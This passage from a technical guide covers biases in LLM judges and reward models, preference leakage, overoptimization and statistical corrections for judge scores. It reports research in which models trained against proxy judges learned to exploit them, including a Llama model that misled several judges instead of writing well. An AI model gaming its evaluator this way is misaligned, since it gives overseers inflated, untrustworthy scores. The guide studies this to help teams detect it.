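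Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

Some current reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They paired an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct solution that averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model from OpenAssistant picked the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer models picked it less often, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think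 they overcorrected.

A reward model with this fault would give too low a score to a fine-tuned model that had learned to explain its steps. Because a reward model may be biased in either direction, the padding test should check for a drop in score as well as a rise.

Fein and colleagues also corrected the bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal representations of wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from each answer's representation before computing its score. This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without noticeably reducing accuracy. The method requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open reward model has.

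Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a reward model discouraged from using length may rely more on flattery or a confident tone, because these features often occur together. It also cites work in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### Headings, lists and confident tone

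Formatting may affect judges even more than length does. Soumik wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position can't explain these scores.

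Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, but the two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices are a weak standard.

The preference also depended on the subject. Claude always chose markdown on mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference on creative writing. GPT-4o favored markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and prose on creative writing (−0.45). Each score is based on only 20 comparisons.

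The strength of the length effect also varies by task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' ranking on one set of medical questions and 3.00 places in six-turn medical conversations. A test on general chat questions is therefore a poor guide to how much length affects the judging of customer service answers.

Formatting is easier to test than length because a short program can remove the markdown from both versions' answers without changing a word. If the new version's win rate falls from 58% to 51% when the judge compares the plain-text answers, formatting accounted for most of its lead. If customers read the answers as plain-text email, plain text is the right input for the judge anyway.

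*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models at scoring time for length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

A preference for a confident tone is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this phrase than with it. When the phrase was added to the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

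This could mislead a team that fine-tuned its model to admit uncertainty about a refund instead of inventing a rule. The team could test whether its evaluator penalizes such admissions of uncertainty by adding the same warning to 50 answers that people have marked as wrong.

### Do current judges ignore length?

In a large study, Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that validation no longer needs to emphasize length bias when judges compare pairs with a standard prompt, but cautioned that they had used only one prompt and that the bias might reappear with others.

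A correlation near zero between answer length and a judge's choices is strange even for an unbiased judge. If the better answer is also the longer one in 60% of pairs, and a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time regardless of length, it will pick the longer answer in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, a correlation of about 0.12. In that case, a correlation of zero would point to a bias against length. If people's votes on MT-Bench favor longer answers, as they do on Compar:IA, judges that usually agree with those votes should show some correlation too.

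The correlations are also closer to zero than we would expect by chance. With 2,391 pairs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.02 from zero, yet all 21 were within 0.011. This is less surprising given that the judges saw the same pairs and often made the same choices, but the figures remain doubtful.

A mix-up in the swapped runs could produce this pattern. If a program swaps the answers but not their recorded lengths, a preference for longer answers creates a positive correlation in one order and a negative one in the other, and the two cancel. This is only a guess about Norman and colleagues' calculation, but Soumik had to correct a similar mistake in an earlier analysis, which confused an answer's position with its length.

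Other studies found clear effects in some of the same judges. Zarei and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 in comparisons of summaries, using judges that included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B. Norman and colleagues report 0.010 and 0.002 for those two. Llama 3.3 70B clearly favored the longer answers in Soumik's test, but Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 for it. Both sets of results could be correct because the tasks differ, but the near-zero figures don't justify skipping a padding test.

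### Better agreement with people can come with more length bias

Soumik's main experiment, published in April 2026, compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Five judges each compared the same 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that humans had also judged. The runs took place from April to June 2025, so the models are old.

The most successful method combined three others. The judge scored five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, reasoned step by step, and saw each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. The last two columns give the preference for longer answers on the 50 expanded pairs:

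| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, both orders only | Agreement, combined method | Length preference, plain | Length preference, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
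| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are too large to be due to chance, while the results for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro barely changed. With the combined method, Gemini Flash agreed with people at least as often as Claude did and cost about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's price.

More than half of the improvement for Gemini Flash and Llama came from counting a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. People had called 24% of the pairs ties, but with the plain prompt these two models did so on only about 4%. Counting ties this way made most of the judges less accurate on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where one answer is clearly better.

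Agreement with people rose for four of the five judges, and all four also shifted toward longer answers. None of these shifts is conclusive with 50 pairs, but higher agreement doesn't guarantee less length bias. The criteria may have contributed, since scoring completeness can favor longer answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but most of it remained.

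A team that rewrites its judge's prompt to better match its hand labels should therefore rerun the padding and formatting tests. Otherwise, if a new version of the fine-tuned model writes longer answers and the judge grades long answers too leniently, the scores could show a false gain, as in the earlier example of polished bad answers.

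## When the evaluator is related to the model under test

Swapping, padding and reformatting answers can expose errors that a judge makes with any model. Other errors arise only when the evaluator and the model under test are related. The two may belong to the same model family, the model may have been trained on text the judge generated, or it may have been trained to score higher with that evaluator.

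### Judges that prefer their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs or those of a related model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested it on 2,000 news articles from two datasets. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarized the articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probability it gave to its own summary.

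This design can detect a bias without hand labels. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If their judgments were consistent with each other, the two figures would add up to 100%, not 130%. In the study, the sum was above 100% for every pair of judges. The sum doesn't show which of the two judges is biased.

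GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as they got better at recognizing it. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even preferred another author's summary when it was labeled with their own name. A judge's prompt should therefore never include the name of the model that wrote an answer.

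Sometimes a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used math, factual and programming questions with checkable answers, and looked at pairs in which one answer was correct and the other incorrect. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is seldom the incorrect one in the pair.

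Even the 86% may not be favoritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong solution no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They attribute 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments to the judges' uncertainty and 10.4% to a preference for their own answers.

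That split probably understates the bias of strong judges. The 89.6% seems to be an average of percentage reductions, in which a judge that scored its own wrong answers lower than other models' wrong answers counts as more than 100% explained. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong math answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. So more than a third of its self-preference remained, though this result covers only 20 questions. On 50 general-knowledge questions, 19 of 62 points remained.

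Judges may also share a preference for model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 choices in which five models from 2023 and 2024 compared human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Judges favored their own text by only 1.9 points more than this shared preference predicted, a difference that chance could explain. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

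This shared preference can affect scores when a team fine-tunes on replies written by its own staff. If the fine-tuned model sounds more human, a judge from any company may score it lower for that reason alone.

### Judges from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family bias with open models from four families, and no judge scored its own text. The obvious method is to compare a judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0% and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge appeared unbiased, giving Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

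But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so a fairer test keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Judges from the other three families gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, while the Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 points higher. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 across all four. Adjusting for human verdicts on part of the data did not reduce the effect.

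Familiarity seems to explain much of this effect. On average, a judge assigned each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to a token in another family's answers, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect. Family bias also appears in more recent judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, and they were modestly less likely to rate a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

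Family bias should do little harm when a team compares two versions of one model, because both versions get roughly the same lift. But if the team compares a fine-tuned Qwen with a fine-tuned Llama, a Qwen judge's bias could determine which model scores higher. A lift of 6.7 points is nearly as large as the median published improvement of 7.0 points in Anand's audit.

### When the judge wrote the training data

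The lift no longer cancels out if fine-tuning itself creates the relation. Many teams ask a strong model to write their training examples and later use the same model as the judge, so only the new version has learned the judge's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a separate copy of a small base model on each one's answers. The large models then judged these "students" against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. For each student, the researchers calculated

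leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers its own teacher and the other student's teacher. The published score is the mean for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so the leakage is 10 / 50 = 20%. It is also 20% for Gemini's student. For evenly matched students, a score of 20% therefore means that changing the judge moves the win rate by 20 points.

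These are the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the base model:

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, close version (such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
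| Same family, older version (such as GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

With a score of 23.6%, two equally good students would each win about 62% of comparisons when judged by their own teacher and about 38% when judged by the other's. If each judge's bias accounts for half of that 24-point gap, a team that uses its model's teacher as the judge could report a 62% win rate for a new version that is no better than the old one.

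The second and third rows show that the bias persists through an intermediate model. This may also matter for small judges, since JudgeLM and Prometheus learned from GPT-4's verdicts. A team that trained its model on GPT-4's text would still have a related evaluator if it ran one of these judges on its own hardware. Li and colleagues tested chains of writers rather than judges, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

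Two judges can have a low leakage score and still be biased. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% with one base model and 1.7% with another), but 16% to 28% for the pairs that included Gemini. The low scores mean that GPT-4o and Llama gave similar win rates. Both could be unbiased, or both could favor the same style, and the score doesn't use human verdicts, which would distinguish the two cases.

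Training on the judge's verdicts does less damage than training on its text. When the teachers only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. When the student trained on text, the score rose steadily as the teacher's share of the training data grew, and the researchers found no share low enough to be safe.

Asking a judge whether it recognizes its student is not a useful test, because the three judges' accuracy was close to guessing. The teacher's style was detectable, however, since a small trained classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove that style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

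Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge's bias. Using human verdicts as the reference, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its students than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt left it almost the same, at 18.3. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, but choosing an unrelated judge is simpler.

### When training rewards a higher score

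The evaluator and the model under test are most closely related when the model was trained to maximize the evaluator's score. Every evaluator overrates some answers, and training teaches the model to produce them. The result is overoptimization, in which the evaluator's score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

To observe this directly, researchers would need people to label many outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

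As optimization continued, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

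The researchers measured how far optimization had moved the model's answers from those of the starting model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on the number of answers, n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

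best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain as d grows. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α / β − 1.

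The values of α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at d = 2 and KL = 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

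In this example, 16 answers give 90% of the greatest possible gain, so stopping early sacrifices little of it. Going far past the peak loses more, and the proxy's score doesn't show the loss.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training pairs allowed more optimization before the decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than guessing. The main weakness is that the gold model is a reward model like the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and people might notice the decline sooner than it does.

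In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the KL distance a proxy can safely support grows with the logarithm of its number of training pairs. Going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 therefore adds about as much safe distance as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so a team can't eliminate overoptimization by adding a few thousand labels.

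The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO. Discouraging long answers did not fix the decline and may have made it worse.

### Models that learned to mislead their judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the same design to small judges. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its grades. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave only a grade, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to get higher grades from the Qwen3 judges.

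Models trained with non-reasoning judges ended up exploiting the judge, whatever its size. Most reached the top grade of 9 from the judge used in training, while their grades from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this decline. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge detailed criteria for each prompt, written by the gold judge, didn't prevent it.

Training with reasoning judges raised the gold judge's grades as well, but it did not solve the problem. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). When the researchers read the Llama model's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of learning to write well. The misled judges included the much larger gold judge and GPT-4.1, which scored the benchmark. Rewriting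 the gold judge's instructions several times did not stop this.

Ordinary agreement figures did not predict these outcomes. Before the reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 against 0.859. Training against a judge produces unusual outputs, which a check on ordinary outputs does not cover.

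The result also shows that a second judge may not give an independent opinion. Llama's outputs misled three judges, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the small Qwen judge had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b. Human readers caught the problem, and a judge without these connections might have too.

### Keeping the evaluator out of training

The final evaluation should not use a model that took part in training, whether by writing training answers, labelling preference pairs, filtering the data or providing the reward. A team should decide before training which evaluator to reserve for this, and record which models it uses for everything else.

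Using an evaluator to choose a checkpoint also reduces its independence, though far less. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. For an acceptance rate near 60%, this is 1.3 percentage points with 5,000 outputs per checkpoint and 6.5 points with 200. The team can remove this inflation by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

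The held-out evaluator should come from a different model family than both the model under test and the evaluator used in training. The developer's name doesn't establish this, because a small judge or reward model may have been trained on labels from another company's model. Its documentation should list the source of those labels. If it doesn't, the team can have two evaluators judge the same pairs of old and new answers. A large difference between their win rates means at least one is wrong, and hand labels on the disputed pairs can show which.

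A team that trains against an evaluator should also label outputs by hand at several checkpoints. Suppose the customer-service team uses its judge's verdicts as the reward and labels 200 outputs at each of four points:

| Training steps | Judge accepts | People accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 500 | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 75% | 61% | 14 points |
| 1,500 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

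By the judge's score alone, the last checkpoint would look best, although people accept fewer of its answers than they did at step 500. A constant or shrinking gap between the judge's acceptance rate and people's would be no cause for alarm. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.9 and 0.7, the gap would shrink as the answers improved, because the judge would have fewer bad answers to accept by mistake. A widening gap means the judge's error rates have changed, and the team should stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

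With 200 labels, the margin of error is about ±6 points for each gap and ±8 points for the change between two gaps, so the rise from 6 to 14 is borderline but the rise to 30 is clear. The 800 labels would cost $240 at the crowdworker rate used earlier. The second evaluator can score every checkpoint in between, which helps the team decide where to use the labels.

A sudden jump in the score is also a good reason to read a sample of outputs before trusting the improvement. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's grades rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the trained models had learned to produce outputs that misled it.

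## Combining hand labels with automated scores

The customer-service team's 200 hand labels gave an estimate of 60% for the share of acceptable outputs, plus or minus 6.8 points, while the judge's 5,000 verdicts gave 66%. Because the judge also scored the hand-labelled outputs, the team can use the labels to measure the judge's bias and remove it. The methods for doing this differ considerably in precision, and the oldest gives a wider margin of error than the hand labels alone.

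### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

If θ is the true share of acceptable outputs, the judge's acceptances come partly from good outputs and partly from bad ones:

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a reported 66% is corrected to (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

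The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the gap between how often the judge accepts good outputs and how often it accepts bad ones. Here it is 90% − 30%, or 0.6. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so no formula can recover the true share of good outputs from its acceptance rate.

The team can't subtract six points from every score, because the judge's error depends on θ. This judge scores a model at 0.3 + 0.6θ, which is correct only when 75% of outputs are acceptable. It overrates models below that level and underrates those above it, so a model with 90% acceptable outputs would get 84%.

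In practice the team has to estimate both error rates from its labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of automated verdicts, m₀ is the number of labelled bad outputs, and m₁ is the number of labelled good ones. Increasing n shrinks only the first term. With 5,000 verdicts and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the three terms are 0.000045, 0.000336 and 0.000324. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00196 and a margin of ±8.7 percentage points.

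For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate before computing the interval. In their simulation of a judge with exactly these error rates, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except when the true share was near 75%.

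An even split between good and bad outputs is close to ideal for this judge, but nobody knows which outputs are bad before labelling them. Finding 100 bad ones would require labelling about 250 randomly chosen outputs. A random sample of 200 has about 120 good and 80 bad outputs, which gives a margin of ±8.9 points.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates and measures the lean directly:

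estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (hand label − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample

In the team's sample, 12 wrong rejections and 24 wrong acceptances give an average difference of (12 − 24) / 200 = −6 points, so the estimate is 66% − 6% = 60%. The estimate's variance is the sampling variance of the judge's average plus the variance of the difference divided by the number of labels. This is 0.2244/5,000 + 0.1764/200 = 0.00093, which gives a margin of ±6.0 points.

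This is an improvement on ±6.8, but PPI trusts the judge fully, whatever its quality. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that depends on how useful the automated scores are. For an average, their formula is

estimate = hand-label average + w × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

The bracket shows whether the labelled sample looks better or worse to the judge than the full set does. With w = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with w = 1 the formula is plain PPI. The best weight is

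w = covariance of labels and verdicts / [variance of verdicts × (1 + labels/verdicts)]

For the judge in the running example, this is 0.144 / (0.2244 × 1.04) = 0.62. The margin falls to ±5.4 points. Matching that by hand labelling alone would take about 317 labels, so the judge adds the equivalent of 117 labels, worth $35 at the crowdworker rate used earlier.

A team can get almost the same result without computing a weight. Of the labelled outputs, people accepted 108 of the 132 that the judge accepted (81.8%) and 12 of the 68 that it rejected (17.6%). Applying those shares to the full set gives 0.66 × 81.8% + 0.34 × 17.6% = 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimator from this idea and proves that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, it is as precise as PPI with the best weight.

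The weighted formula also works for win rates, with people's preferences as the labels, and for reward models. The arbitrary scale of reward scores doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every score cancels inside the bracket and doubling every score halves the best weight. The team also doesn't need to choose a cut-off for the scores.

### Why a correction can be worse than ignoring the judge

When the labels come from a random sample of the same outputs, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the weighted formula with w = 1/J, or 1.67 for this judge. That is far above the best weight of 0.62. Two possible samples show what the weight does:

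| | Sample with more good outputs than usual | Sample where the judge erred more than usual |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 126 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Judge accepts | 135 of 200 | 138 of 200 |
| Hand labels alone | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted PPI (w = 0.62) | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Plain PPI | 61.5% | 57.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60.5% | 54.3% |

In both samples, the judge accepted more than its usual 66% of outputs. If the sample has too many good outputs, a large downward correction is right, and Rogan–Gladen comes closest to the true 60%. The same correction moves the estimate away from the truth if the judge happened to make more mistakes. The team can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause, and a weight of 0.62 is the best compromise on average.

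A worse judge makes the choice of method more important. These are the margins for a true share of 60% with 200 labels and 5,000 verdicts:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels of each kind | ±8.7 | ±15.5 |
| Plain PPI | ±6.0 | ±7.4 |
| Weighted PPI | ±5.4 | ±6.2 |

With the worse judge, even plain PPI gives a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the automated scores exceeds twice their covariance with the labels. For the worse judge, the variance is 0.230 and twice the covariance is 0.192.

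Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, so Rogan–Gladen is a poor default when the labels are a random sample of the outputs under test. Weighted PPI should never do worse than hand labels alone in large samples. The guarantee is weaker with few labels, because the team must estimate the weight from those same labels.

Tests on real judges are consistent with this arithmetic. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (October 2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. They compared how many labels it takes to measure a judge's error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction with how many it takes to measure the model's accuracy directly. Even with unlimited verdicts and an ideal split of labels, the correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and model. On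 MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did not need fewer labels for any pair.

The best case was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where direct labelling would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as correcting the judge's verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as ignoring them. With the cost of running the judge included, the six useful pairs of judge and model broke even at hand-label prices from about $0.09 to $21.55. At the crowdworker price of $0.30 per label, only one pair would have saved money. These results are a strong argument against Rogan–Gladen for this purpose, but Choi and colleagues didn't run the same comparison for weighted PPI.

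Lee and colleagues similarly found that, if half the outputs are acceptable and the judge's two error rates are equal, their correction beats hand labels only when sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

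### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the labels

More verdicts can't make up for a mediocre judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat weighted PPI when both the labels and the verdicts are pass or fail and the samples are random. With unlimited verdicts, each hand label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

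labels, where ρ is the correlation between the hand labels and the judge's verdicts. For the running judge, ρ² is 0.385 and the limit is 1.63. Five million verdicts would raise the value of the 200 labels only from 317 to about 325.

By their main theorem, the limit is at most two if the judge agrees with people on at least half the outputs, but no more often than the model under test produces an acceptable one. The judge then makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so a program that accepted every output would match people at least as often as the judge does. Under these conditions, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5, and even the best correction can't save more than half the labels.

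The theorem doesn't apply yet to the running example, because the judge agrees with people on 82% of outputs, which is higher than the model's 60% success rate. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the theorem would apply once the model's success rate passed 87.5%. At a 90% success rate, each hand label combined with the judge's scores would be worth at most 1.32 hand labels alone. Fine-tuning can therefore make the judge less useful by improving the model.

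A judge can agree with people often and still be no help. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, a judge that accepts 90% at random agrees with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about quality, so no correction can make them useful.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a value above two only when the strongest judges of the time evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict raised the value every time, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

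The factor-two limit doesn't hold when judging is much easier than answering. This may be true for a small judge with a good reference answer, or for a judge trained on plenty of data for a narrow task. The limit also doesn't hold when a strong judge evaluates a small model, which is common when a company fine-tunes a cheap model for everyday use. Even then, the team should calculate ρ² from its own labels before assuming a larger saving.

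### When the labelled outputs have a different mix

Rogan–Gladen has one real advantage, which is that it can use labels from a set with a different share of good outputs. Suppose the team labelled 200 outputs of the old version, of which 50% were acceptable, and wants to score the new version, whose true share is 60%. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, it accepts 60% of the old outputs and 66% of the new ones. The methods then give:

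| Method | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 50% |
| Weighted PPI (w = 0.6) | 53.6% |
| Plain PPI | 56% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% |

PPI corrects the new scores using the judge's average bias on the old outputs, which was ten points, but the bias on the new outputs is six. Rogan–Gladen reuses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true share was 50% and the share among labelled outputs ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

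The method therefore seems to let a team that evaluates a new version every month collect hand labels only once, but this assumes that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs stay the same from one set to another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into its results.

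### Measuring the judge's errors for each model

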